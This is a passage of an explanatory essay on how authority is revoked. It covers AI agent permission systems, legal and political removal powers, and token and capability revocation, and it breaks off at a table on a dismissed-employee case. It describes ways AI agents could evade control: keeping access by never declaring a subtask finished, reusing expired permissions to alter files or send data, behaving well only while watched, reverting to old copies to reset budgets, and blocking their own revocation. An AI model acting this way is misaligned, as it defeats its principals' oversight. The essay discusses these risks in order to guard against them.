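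### Permissions that close when a subtask ends

An expiry date is also a crude guide to when an AI agent has finished with a permission, since a subtask may take seconds or hours. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, instead ended the permission when the work ended. The paper tests Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools.

In one example, the agent has to add a time-limit setting to one file and carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it needs the second file, it asks for access, and Portico checks the request against rules written before the task began. If the rules allow it, Portico issues a temporary key for that file. Once the tests pass, the key stops working and disappears from the agent's list of options. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new key.

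An agent that could decide when a subtask was over could keep its access by never declaring it finished. Portico therefore ignores the agent's own statements about completion and closes a permission only after an event from a trusted source, such as a test that Portico ran, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by an authorised person.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing Portico with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents completed the task in all ten runs under both systems. When they then tried to use the old permission again, Portico rejected all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In six further cases, the agents tried to use an expired permission to change files, alter version-control data or send data over the network. Portico blocked all six attempts, and the other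 system allowed them all.

The result is nearly inevitable, because a system that never withdraws a permission will keep honouring it. The experiments also deliberately prompted the agent to reuse the permission, so they don't measure how often an agent would try this unprompted. But in these ten runs, withdrawing the permission didn't stop the agent from finishing its work.

Portico did less well in other runs. Across 42 combinations of model and task on real software projects, agents completed 31 tasks under Portico and all 42 when permissions stayed open until the end. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to permissions that closed too early, rules that gave no way to reopen them and models that didn't ask for access again. In the main test on such projects, agents completed all 14 tasks under every system. The share of tasks lost in the harder runs, about a quarter, measures B, the loss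 from stopping a good agent. That loss would be worth accepting to protect a bank's payment system, but probably not to protect a folder of draft web pages.

On tasks designed to need extra access partway through, agents with a fixed, narrow set of permissions succeeded 21% of the time. Agents that could ask Portico for more succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 97% for agents with broad access throughout. A principal can therefore start an agent with narrow permissions and see a relatively small drop in success rate, provided the agent can ask for more.

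### Raising and lowering an AI agent's permissions

Other proposals adjust an AI agent's permissions for as long as it operates. Tomašev and colleagues would have a principal reconsider the arrangement when the task changes, when a service the agent relies on fails or becomes more expensive, or when more urgent work arrives. The principal would also reconsider it if the agent makes slow progress, overspends, fails checks or stops responding. If the damage can be undone, software may reassign the work automatically. A failure in critical work that can't be undone should lead to immediate termination or a decision by a human.

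They also propose "circuit breakers", which cancel an agent's credentials as soon as its reputation score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. This is risky when bad agents are rare, because most of the agents cut off could be good ones. With the alarm in the earlier example, 11 of every 12 would be. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a task could bounce between barely qualified agents, or that one failure could set off a wave of reassignments. Their remedies include waiting periods, slower changes to reputation scores and higher fees for frequent reassignment.

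Zhang and Zhang (2026) warn in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an AI agent with a spotless record may no longer be the agent the user approved, or may have moved on to work the user never considered. They describe six classes of change that should prompt a review of the agent's permissions.

| What has changed | Example for an AI purchasing agent | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | It switches to a new language model | Reassess it, and continue only if the grant allows for such a change |
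| Tools and access | It gains a connection to the company's bank | Recalculate what it may do, then narrow its permissions or request a new grant |
| Delegation | It creates a helper to compare prices | Give the helper less authority, tied to its subtask |
| Stage of the task | It moves from comparing prices to placing orders | Set separate permissions for each stage |
| Trusted information | It saves text from a supplier's website as a rule for later orders | Track where the rule came from, and review it before important actions |
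| Safeguards | The approval step for large orders stops working | Block the agent until someone outside its control fixes the problem |

In their scheme, the user decides at the start which of these changes leave the grant in force, and any other change suspends it. The user also sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Within that ceiling, the system can lower the agent's active permissions at any time, but can raise them only if specified evidence supports it. Suppose the manufacturer sets a ceiling of $10,000 per order and starts its AI agent at $1,000. A good record might raise the limit to $5,000 and eventually to $10,000, but raising it to $20,000 would require a new grant.

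Zhang and Zhang accept gradual increases like those that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but object to any scheme in which performance can raise the ceiling on the agent's authority. The agent often produces the evidence of its own performance, such as test results and task histories, and skill at a job doesn't show that it can resist manipulation. Their objection is persuasive, because a hundred honest orders for $500 are little evidence of what an agent would do with $50,000. It could behave well only until it is given more authority.

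Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a fixed ceiling gives little protection if the user sets it too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low. The list of changes involves a similar choice. Cancelling the grant after any alteration to the agent would catch everything, but it would also stop many harmless updates. Watching only the agent's list of tools would miss a move from comparing prices to placing orders with the same tools. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitor sees every relevant action, judges its effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. They haven't yet measured how often their scheme would suspend agents unnecessarily.

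In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, the resources that an AI agent has already accessed during a task can only reduce what it may do next. A purchasing agent that opened the payroll records, for example, might lose permission to email suppliers for the rest of the task. The rule makes sense if a leak would do far more harm than a delay. But an agent may access many sensitive records during a long task, and if it can only lose permissions, it may be unable to finish unless someone grants it new ones.

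## Who holds the power to revoke, and who can block it?

The person with the best evidence that an agent's authority should be withdrawn or narrowed may lack the power to do it. A warehouse manager may notice that the buyer is ordering parts nobody needs, but only the owner can dismiss the buyer. In larger organisations, several people may share that power, or one of them may be able to block the others from using it.

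### When a principal cannot revoke

A principal can normally dismiss an agent, even in breach of contract and even if the agent has her own money at stake. Suppose the manufacturer pays its buyer a share of the savings she negotiates, and she expects to earn $50,000 from a deal she has almost completed. According to *By Terms Of Original Agreement*, a section of an older legal textbook, an agent's interest in the agency itself, however large, can't prevent the principal from ending it. She can sue for her lost share, but she can't insist on finishing the deal.

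The main exception is a power that the principal gives as security. The same textbook describes a borrower who takes a $1,000 loan and authorises the lender to collect certain debts as security. The borrower can't revoke that authority. USLegal gives the similar example of a lender who may collect the rents due to a borrower and put them towards the loan.

Sections 3.12 and 3.13 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* contain the modern rule on powers given as security. Such a power has the form of an ordinary grant of authority but exists for the benefit of its holder or a third party. It must protect a right in property, or secure a duty that is separate from the agency relationship. It ends when the borrower repays the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it benefits gives it up. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it survives both an attempt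 to revoke it and the borrower's death.

Courts used to hold that death could end a power that the person who granted it could not revoke. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), a borrower secured loans by authorising the lender to sell the borrower's shares in two ships, then died insolvent. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the borrower could not have revoked the power while alive, but that it ended when he died because the lender had no ownership interest in the ships themselves.

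The exception exists because a borrower has most reason to revoke the lender's power when the lender most needs it. If the manufacturer could miss a loan payment and cancel its bank's right to collect from customers the same day, the security would be worthless. The bank would therefore charge more for the loan or refuse to lend, so the manufacturer also benefits from being unable to revoke the power.

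The exception has to be narrow, or every agent could ask for an irrevocable contract and principals would lose control of the people acting for them. A bank collecting a debt is protecting its own interests, whereas a buyer is supposed to protect the manufacturer's. An AI agent has no loan of its own to protect, so if a bank used one to collect payments, the irrevocable power would belong to the bank, which could still replace the agent at any time.

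### Making a mandate easy or hard to end

When a group delegates authority, its voting rules determine who can take it back. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), for example, a law may allow the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The law must state the conditions of this delegation, which may include that "the European Parliament or the Council may decide to revoke the delegation". Lawmakers therefore have to write the power to revoke into each law.

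The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally have to agree before a law can delegate anything, but either can end the delegation alone. The Commission has no vote on ending it. To do so, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, however many attend. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries in favour and their populations.

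The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the Commission change, for example, the list of AI uses that count as high-risk. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council may revoke this and other delegated powers "at any time". The revocation takes effect the day after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date set in the decision. Rules that the Commission has already put into force remain valid. If the Commission had added software for choosing suppliers to the high-risk list before Parliament revoked the power, a manufacturer using that software would still have to comply, just as it would have to pay for orders that its purchasing agent placed before she was dismissed.

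The delegation also has a time limit, but a weak one. It lasts five years and then, unlike authority under an ordinary sunset clause, renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* requires the objection at least three months before the period ends. A majority that misses this deadline has to use its power to revoke instead.

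In the UN Security Council, ending a mandate that has no end date is as hard as granting it. Both decisions need nine of the fifteen members' votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of those five countries can therefore keep the mandate in force after most members have changed their minds. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

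In November 1990, the UN Security Council authorised member states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and set no end date. The United States led the coalition that did so, and could have vetoed any attempt to withdraw the authority. In 2003, the US and British governments relied on the 1990 resolution in their legal case for invading Iraq.

When a UN Security Council mandate has an end date, the veto helps members who want to end the mandate rather than those who want to keep it. UN peacekeepers had to leave Macedonia in 1999 because China vetoed the renewal of their mandate, although most members supported it. The Council deliberately used the same effect in its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution lifted sanctions, but they would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto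 that decision and so restore the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany began this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese objections.

### Who can dismiss a US regulator?

In the United States, the dispute has been over whether Congress can stop a president from dismissing officials at will. The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. The law permitted dismissal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey without citing any of these causes. The Court reasoned that the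 commission's work was mainly judicial and legislative in character, so its members didn't have to answer to the president.

Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies. From the 1980s, however, the Court increasingly doubted that such agencies were anything but executive. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no statutory cause and told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

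In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who can't be responsible for officials he can't remove. He quoted James Madison's phrase "the chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the public. A voter who dislikes a regulator's decisions can then blame the president, who could have removed the regulator.

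Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a general power of removal and that Congress had set up independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenters also predicted "chaos" over which other officials the ruling covers. The Court left open how the ruling affects specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not expressly settle when a president may directly remove lower-ranking officers.

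The FTC has more than one principal, which complicates the accountability argument. The ruling lets the president replace the commissioners at will, but Congress gave the commission its powers and can take them back. Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have delegated so much if it had known that presidents could do this. To withdraw the powers, Congress would have to pass a law. The president could veto it and has an interest in doing so, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

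The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress could also limit the agencies by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve a decision. These rules would make it harder for a president to use an agency after replacing its members, but they would also slow the agency down or leave it unable to act.

### Why would a principal give up the power to revoke?

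On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), while her case continued. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Cook after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

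The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also held that courts can review whether a president has cause, and that cause must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. If any alleged misstep were enough, a governor would know that the president could find a pretext to dismiss her, and this would affect her votes. The threat of revocation would work much as it does on the manufacturer's buyer, but it would push the governor towards what the president wanted instead of sound policy. Unlike a dismissed buyer, Cook could keep her job while the courts considered her case.

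The usual reason for protecting central bankers is that governments are tempted to break their promises about inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983) expressed the problem as a formula in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. Let π be inflation in per cent, and e the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. In a simple version, the government's loss is

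π²/2 − b·(π − e).

The first part is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which temporarily raises employment. b measures how much the government values that benefit. Once people have fixed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of b and the government gets no extra employment. If b is 4, inflation is 4% and the loss is 8. A government that could commit to zero inflation would have no loss.

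Now suppose the government appoints a central banker who aims for zero inflation, but people think there is a one in four chance that it will overrule her and choose 4%, so they expect inflation of 1%. If she delivers zero, inflation is lower than people expected, and the resulting fall in employment causes a loss of 4. The average loss is 2 once we include the years when the government does overrule her. This is better than 8, but the power to overrule her causes a loss even in years when the government doesn't use it.

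*Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) states that this kind of delegation makes a promise more credible only if the agent does not share the principal's temptation to break it and the principal cannot influence the agent's decisions. This is almost the opposite of the advice for choosing a buyer, who should want what the manufacturer wants and follow its instructions.

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, used this difference to separate agents from trustees. He argues that agents, who save their principals time or supply expertise, should stay close to their principals' wishes, while trustees, who make long-term commitments credible, need independence from the people who appointed them. Rasmusen (1997), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, treats central bankers and judges as trustees. In a legal trust, one person sets the rules and a trustee administers them on behalf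 of the beneficiaries. Rasmusen adds that public trustees often care more about pride, policy, position and power than about money, so the salary-based deterrence that works on a buyer may explain little of their behavior.

Unlike the bank that collects a borrower's debts for its own benefit, a trustee such as a central banker acts for others. Her independence has to be justified by its benefit to the public rather than by a need to protect her own money, and the public may disagree that it is better off.

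The democratic objection to this protection is that voters can't remove the people who set interest rates, even though higher rates can put people out of work and make mortgages more expensive, while savers gain. The protection also lets one generation of politicians bind the next, and it covers mistaken central bankers as well as good ones. The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that officials should answer to a president who answers to the voters, which supports this objection. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from that reasoning.

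In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), Majone responded by treating accountability as a problem of institutional design. A central bank can publish its reasons, explain its decisions to legislators and work towards a target that outsiders can check. These measures help voters judge whether the arrangement should continue, though they don't give voters the power to dismiss anyone.

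How hard a delegation is to revoke also matters. Congress could change the Federal Reserve's independence with an ordinary law, but changing the European Central Bank's independence would require all EU member states to agree to a treaty change. The argument for a trustee is strongest when the principal's own temptation is the main problem, the task is narrow and a legislature can still change the rules. It is weaker for an agency like the FTC, which enforces about 80 statutes and has no single target to meet.

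### Who can stop an AI agent?

The power to stop an AI agent is usually spread across several organisations. Suppose a software company builds the manufacturer's purchasing agent on a language model from another developer, and the agent places orders through a supplier's website. The table shows what each party can cut off.

| Party | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The software company's access to a model on the developer's servers | The agent, if it switches to another model; copies of a model that others have downloaded |
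| Software company that runs the agent | The program, its tools and its work for any customer | Another program's use of the manufacturer's login, if the login still works |
| Manufacturer, as the user | The agent's permission to order in its name | The agent's work for other customers |
| Supplier, as the service provider | The agent's login and any order on its own website | Orders from other suppliers |

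Only the manufacturer is the principal for these orders. The others can interrupt the orders because they control something the agent needs, and may do so for their own reasons. A supplier may block the agent to limit fraud, and a developer may cut off a software company that breaks the developer's terms of use.

An order goes through only if all four parties allow it, so each party can veto an action, whereas the Security Council's reverse veto keeps an action going. If each party independently had an even chance of noticing and stopping a harmful order, one in sixteen harmful orders would get past all four. In practice, more would probably get through, because the parties may rely on the same information or expect somebody else to check.

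Letting several parties stop the agent also causes more interruptions. If each of four parties wrongly cut it off in 1% of months, independently of the others, the manufacturer would lose its agent in about 4% of months. A factory can put up with that if a person can place the orders instead, but a hospital that uses an AI agent to order blood may not be able to.

Any of the four can stop a particular order, but none can necessarily stop everything the agent does. The developer can't recall a model that the software company has downloaded, and the supplier can't stop the agent from ordering elsewhere. The manufacturer may also depend on the others to enforce its right to revoke. If the software company ignores its request, the manufacturer can ask the supplier to reject the agent's login, which doesn't require the software company's cooperation.

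### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer may also see the developer's ability to interrupt or change a model as a danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the US military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum at a meeting. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

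Anthropic challenged the designation, and courts ruled differently on two versions of it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

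The government's argument has some force, since an army can't rely on a weapon or planning tool that its supplier might alter during an operation. But many developers can change or withdraw models they run for customers, so the argument could apply to much of the industry. The government might answer that a developer that has stated limits on military use is more likely to act on them. The designation would then depend on what Anthropic had said about its intentions, which is close to the issue on which the California court ruled against the government.

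Under agency law, an agent can resign, just as a principal can dismiss her, though she may owe damages if resigning breaches her contract. A developer's withdrawal of its model is similar, except that the developer makes the decision, not the model. Most principals can cope with a resignation, but losing an agent in the middle of a battle could get people killed.

The two sides could reduce the risk by putting a fixed version of the model on the military's own computers and agreeing that the developer would not change it without notice. This would give the military more control over its agent, but no technical arrangement can give both parties the final say over the same model. The developer would find it harder to stop uses it had prohibited, or to withdraw the model quickly after discovering a dangerous fault.

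### Should anyone give AI irrevocable authority?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it regards giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. It also warns that people could grant such power by accident.

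In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. The argument followed a report for Axios by Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. The report claimed that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would eventually give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against losing "agency and control".

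Amodei rejected the description of his views, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-government. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. In a second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei had accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its original report.

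Wang, Altman and Amodei all spoke in favour of human control, so their public positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but it doesn't settle who can take a decision back. A passenger can choose another car tomorrow, but a city that has rebuilt its roads for driverless cars and closed its driving schools would need years to reverse course, even though nobody would have voted to make the authority irrevocable. The Straits Times also reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September. Anthropic can revoke that authority but would find it inconvenient to do so.

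Irrevocable authority might make an AI's promises more credible, which is also an argument for independent central banks. An AI that never faces an election might keep a promise about inflation, or about protecting a forest, that politicians would be tempted to break. But a government chooses a central banker after watching her career, gives her a narrow task and can rely on her to leave at the end of her term. A model's good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave with far more power, as Zhang and Zhang argued about spending limits. Until developers can tell reliable models from those that behave well only when checked, the harm from a mistaken permanent grant seems much greater than the benefit of a more credible promise.

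A government that wanted a more independent AI system could give it a fixed term and protect it from arbitrary dismissal. The government could let either of two elected bodies end the arrangement, as the EU does with the Commission, and require a new vote to renew it. The AI system should have no vote on its own revocation and no control over the computers that carry it out, or it could gain an unintended power to block revocation.

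## How does software take a permission back?

After the manufacturer decides to end its buyer's authority, a computer still has to start refusing her orders. How soon that happens depends on where the system records what she may do. Some systems keep the record with the resource and check it each time she makes a request. Others give her a credential to present, and then need a way to invalidate it.

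### Access lists and capabilities

Suppose the manufacturer's ordering system keeps a list of the accounts that may place orders, called an access list, and checks it whenever an order arrives. An administrator can revoke the buyer's permission by removing her account from the list, and her next order fails.

The other basic design uses capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and lets the holder use it. The system guarantees that nobody can forge one, so it doesn't need to check who is presenting it.

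Access lists and capabilities differ in who can change the permissions they store. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, draw permissions as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access list is a column, stored with the file, and a user's capabilities are a row, stored with the user. The owner of a file can edit its access list, but only the holder of a capability can remove it from her own collection.

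Capability systems can also separate agents more finely than access lists can. Access lists usually name accounts, so every program a user starts has all of that user's permissions. In a capability system, each running program can hold its own set.

Deleting a line can also destroy evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each AI agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent can no longer act, but investigators can still find out what it was and what it did.

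### Redell's forwarder

A way to revoke capabilities has existed since the 1970s, but some computer scientists concluded that nobody could revoke one because only the holder can remove it. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that in capability systems "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) expected the public to share large computers much as it shares the electricity supply. Users would trade programs and data with people they didn't entirely trust, and trust could change when an employee left or a customer stopped paying. Redell therefore wanted access to be revocable even if holders could pass it on freely.

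Miller and colleagues explain Redell's method with three characters, who can be people or programs. Alice has a capability for Carol and wants to give Bob access that she can take back. She creates a forwarder and a switch that controls it, then gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob sends his messages to the forwarder, which passes them to Carol, so he can use it as if it were Carol. When Alice uses the switch, the forwarder drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has the forwarder, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

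The old claim is therefore true in a narrow sense, because Alice never took away Bob's capability. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the critics looked only at who holds which reference. Bob never held a reference to Carol, so by that measure there was nothing to revoke. But he could reach Carol before and can't now. A principal cares about what Bob can do, so the reply seems decisive to me for systems that can build forwarders.

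The method adds a step to every message, although operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by storing each forwarder's destination. It also makes it harder to see who has access, because a list of users who hold a reference to Carol will omit Bob, even if he uses Carol every day through a forwarder.

The forwarder also fails if Carol gives Bob a direct reference to herself, as Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent places its first order through a forwarder to a supplier's ordering system, and the system replies with a direct link for repeat orders. That link would still work after the forwarder was switched off.

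Networks weaken the guarantee further. Miller and Shapiro wrote their example in a language called E, and say that its version for several machines has "somewhat weaker properties" than one machine can offer. On one computer, Alice's switch can take effect before Bob's next message. If the forwarder runs on a remote server, her instruction takes time to arrive, and doesn't arrive at all while her connection is down. Bob can keep using Carol in the meantime if his own connection to the server works. Alice could run the forwarder on her own machine, but then Bob would lose access whenever she turned the machine off.

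Some recent designs for AI agents revive the idea by leaving passwords and keys with an intermediary. In *SUDP* (2026), the user approves a particular operation and specifies who may use the approval and for how long. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the operation. The agent never receives the credentials, so the user has none to take back. As with Carol's direct link, this works only if the agent has no other means of access.

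### Cancelling a token

Most online services give a program a token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Tokens are more like door keys than Redell's capabilities, because anyone who copies one can usually use it. Miller and colleagues accept that revocation is impossible if capabilities are only copyable keys. A service that uses tokens therefore has to revoke access by changing which tokens it accepts.

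OAuth is the common standard for giving an app access to an account without giving it the password. The app typically receives an access token, which it uses for requests, and a longer-lasting refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. RFC 7009, a 2013 addition to the standard, lets the app send the issuer a request to cancel either token, for example when the user uninstalls the app. It requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens.

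The difference matters because many services never check an access token with the issuer. The token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. Cancelling the refresh token then prevents the app from getting another access token, but the current one works until it expires. Under RFC 7009, the cancellation request also comes from the app. A manufacturer that suspects a problem with its AI agent shouldn't rely on the agent's software to send that request, and needs its own way to tell the issuer to cancel the token.

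A second addition, RFC 7662 from 2015, closes the gap by letting the service send a token to the issuer to check whether it is active. If the service does this for every request, revocation takes effect almost immediately, as it does with an access list. But the issuer then has to handle a check for every request, and a service that saves the answers to reduce this load will keep accepting a cancelled token until the saved answer expires.

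The issuer can also publish a revocation list of cancelled credentials, which each service downloads and checks. How soon a cancellation takes effect then depends on how often the service downloads a new copy. The list can leave out tokens that have already expired, so it only has to cover the past hour's cancellations if tokens last an hour, but a full year's if they last a year.

Restoring a backup can undo any of these measures. If an operator restores last month's version of an AI agent, it may come with permissions the principal has since withdrawn. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes keeping permissions in a ledger outside the agent and treating a restored version as a new agent, which needs a new grant. Money spent before the restore still counts, so an agent can't reset its budget by reverting to an older copy of itself.

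### Credentials that run out

A principal can avoid having to find old credentials by making them expire quickly. Under a lease, the service records that an agent has access until a certain time, and the agent has to renew before then. A short-lived credential has the end time written into it, so a service can enforce the limit without keeping a record. In both cases, the principal revokes access by refusing the next renewal. The clocks have to agree, however, because a service whose clock is two minutes slow will accept a five-minute credential for seven minutes.

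*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours combining a permanent record of the agent's identity with short-lived, narrow permissions. The manufacturer can then keep a continuous history of its purchasing agent even though the agent's permission to order expires every few minutes.

Heartbeat credentials, which last only while renewal signals keep arriving, need even more frequent renewal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes one such scheme, *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, published in May 2026. Whoever granted the agent its credential must regularly prove that it is itself still running. If the proofs stop, the credential stops working within a known time, provided the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys hold. Agents further down the chain also lose access.

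Such a system needs a rule for lost signals, and a strict rule would cut off many honest agents. Suppose a signal goes out every minute and the network loses one in a thousand. An agent that loses access after a single missed signal has a 76% chance of losing it on any given day. If the system cuts off access only after two missed signals in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 700.

Two existing designs treat a missed signal very differently. In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), each device needs the last heartbeat to obtain the next one, so a device that misses one is locked out from then on. This catches devices that an attacker has taken offline to tamper with, but it also locks out a device that no one has tampered with if its battery goes flat. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), which monitors whether AI agents are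 running, waits two and a half intervals before marking an agent as unreachable and restores its status as soon as it receives another signal from the agent. That is reasonable for a status display, but a credential that worked this way would restore a revoked agent's access as soon as the agent sent a message.

### How much can an agent do before its token expires?

Suppose the principal revokes an agent's access at a random moment, and services don't recheck tokens until they expire. On average, half of the token's life remains. With a 60-minute token, that is 30 minutes, so an agent that makes 2 calls per second can make 3,600 more calls. In the worst case, the agent renewed the token just before the revocation and can make 7,200. With a 5-minute token, the average is 300 calls.

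Shorter tokens mean more renewals. If 10,000 agents each renew once an hour, the issuer handles about 3 renewals a second. If they renew every 5 minutes, it handles about 33. In general, for N agents making c calls a second with tokens that last L seconds,

average calls after revocation = c·L/2, and renewals per second = N/L.

Multiplying the two gives c·N/2, which doesn't depend on L, so cutting late calls to a tenth requires ten times as many renewals. The same arithmetic applies when services ask the issuer about tokens and save the answers for a while.

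| Arrangement, for 10,000 agents at 2 calls a second | Average calls after revocation | Requests to the issuer per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 3,600 | about 3 |
| 5-minute token | 300 | about 33 |
| Service checks the token and saves the answer for 10 seconds | 10 | 1,000 |
| Service checks the token at every call | almost none | 20,000 |

A heartbeat every minute with a cut-off at two and a half minutes would allow 240 more calls on average after revocation and require about 167 signals a second. Because the system waits in case a signal has gone missing, this is only slightly faster than a 5-minute token, and it takes five times the traffic. The tokens in the table have no such margin, and renewing them early to be safe would also add traffic.

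What each call can do matters more than the number of calls. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average when permission is withdrawn, so a purchasing agent that places one order a minute could still place 30 orders. At its limit of $10,000 an order, that comes to $300,000. If the manufacturer had limited the agent to $1,000 an order, the total would be $30,000. A principal that can't revoke faster can therefore get some of the same protection by lowering the limit. For an agent that only reads published price lists, a one-hour delay is probably fine.

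These figures count only calls that the agent makes after revocation. Orders that were already waiting in a queue are a separate problem.

### When the issuer cannot be reached

A service that checks every token with its issuer must either refuse or allow access when the issuer doesn't respond. Refusing access, called failing closed, stops agents that still have permission as well as revoked ones, while allowing it, called failing open, means a revoked agent can keep working.

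Failing open looks attractive in an ordinary outage because nearly all the agents asking for access are entitled to it, but it also gives a thief with a stolen token a good reason to block the check. The thief may be able to do so without breaking into anything. For years, web browsers commonly accepted a website's certificate if they couldn't reach the server to check whether it had been revoked, so an attacker who controlled the user's connection could block the query and use a revoked certificate.

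Failing closed makes the issuer a single point of failure. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every agent that depends on it stops during those hours.

Short-lived tokens also fail closed, but after a delay. During a 10-minute outage, about a sixth of the agents with 60-minute tokens would lose access because they couldn't renew. With 5-minute tokens, all of them would lose access within 5 minutes. Shorter token lifetimes therefore make revocation faster but also make legitimate work more vulnerable to an outage.

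*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* takes the strict view that missing information never counts as permission. It allows fallback arrangements, but each needs its own explicit grant. A hospital could, for instance, authorise its agent in advance to order up to ten units of blood, and nothing else, while the issuer is unreachable. This seems better than choosing one rule for every action. During an outage, an operator can let agents keep reading catalogues but stop them from changing a supplier's bank details, since delaying that change by an hour does little harm and a fraudulent change could be expensive.

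### The account that stayed open

The Akhter brothers' case shows what can happen when a company revokes one credential and misses another. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for 18 February 2025, the day they were dismissed.

| Time | What the indictment alleges |
|---|---|
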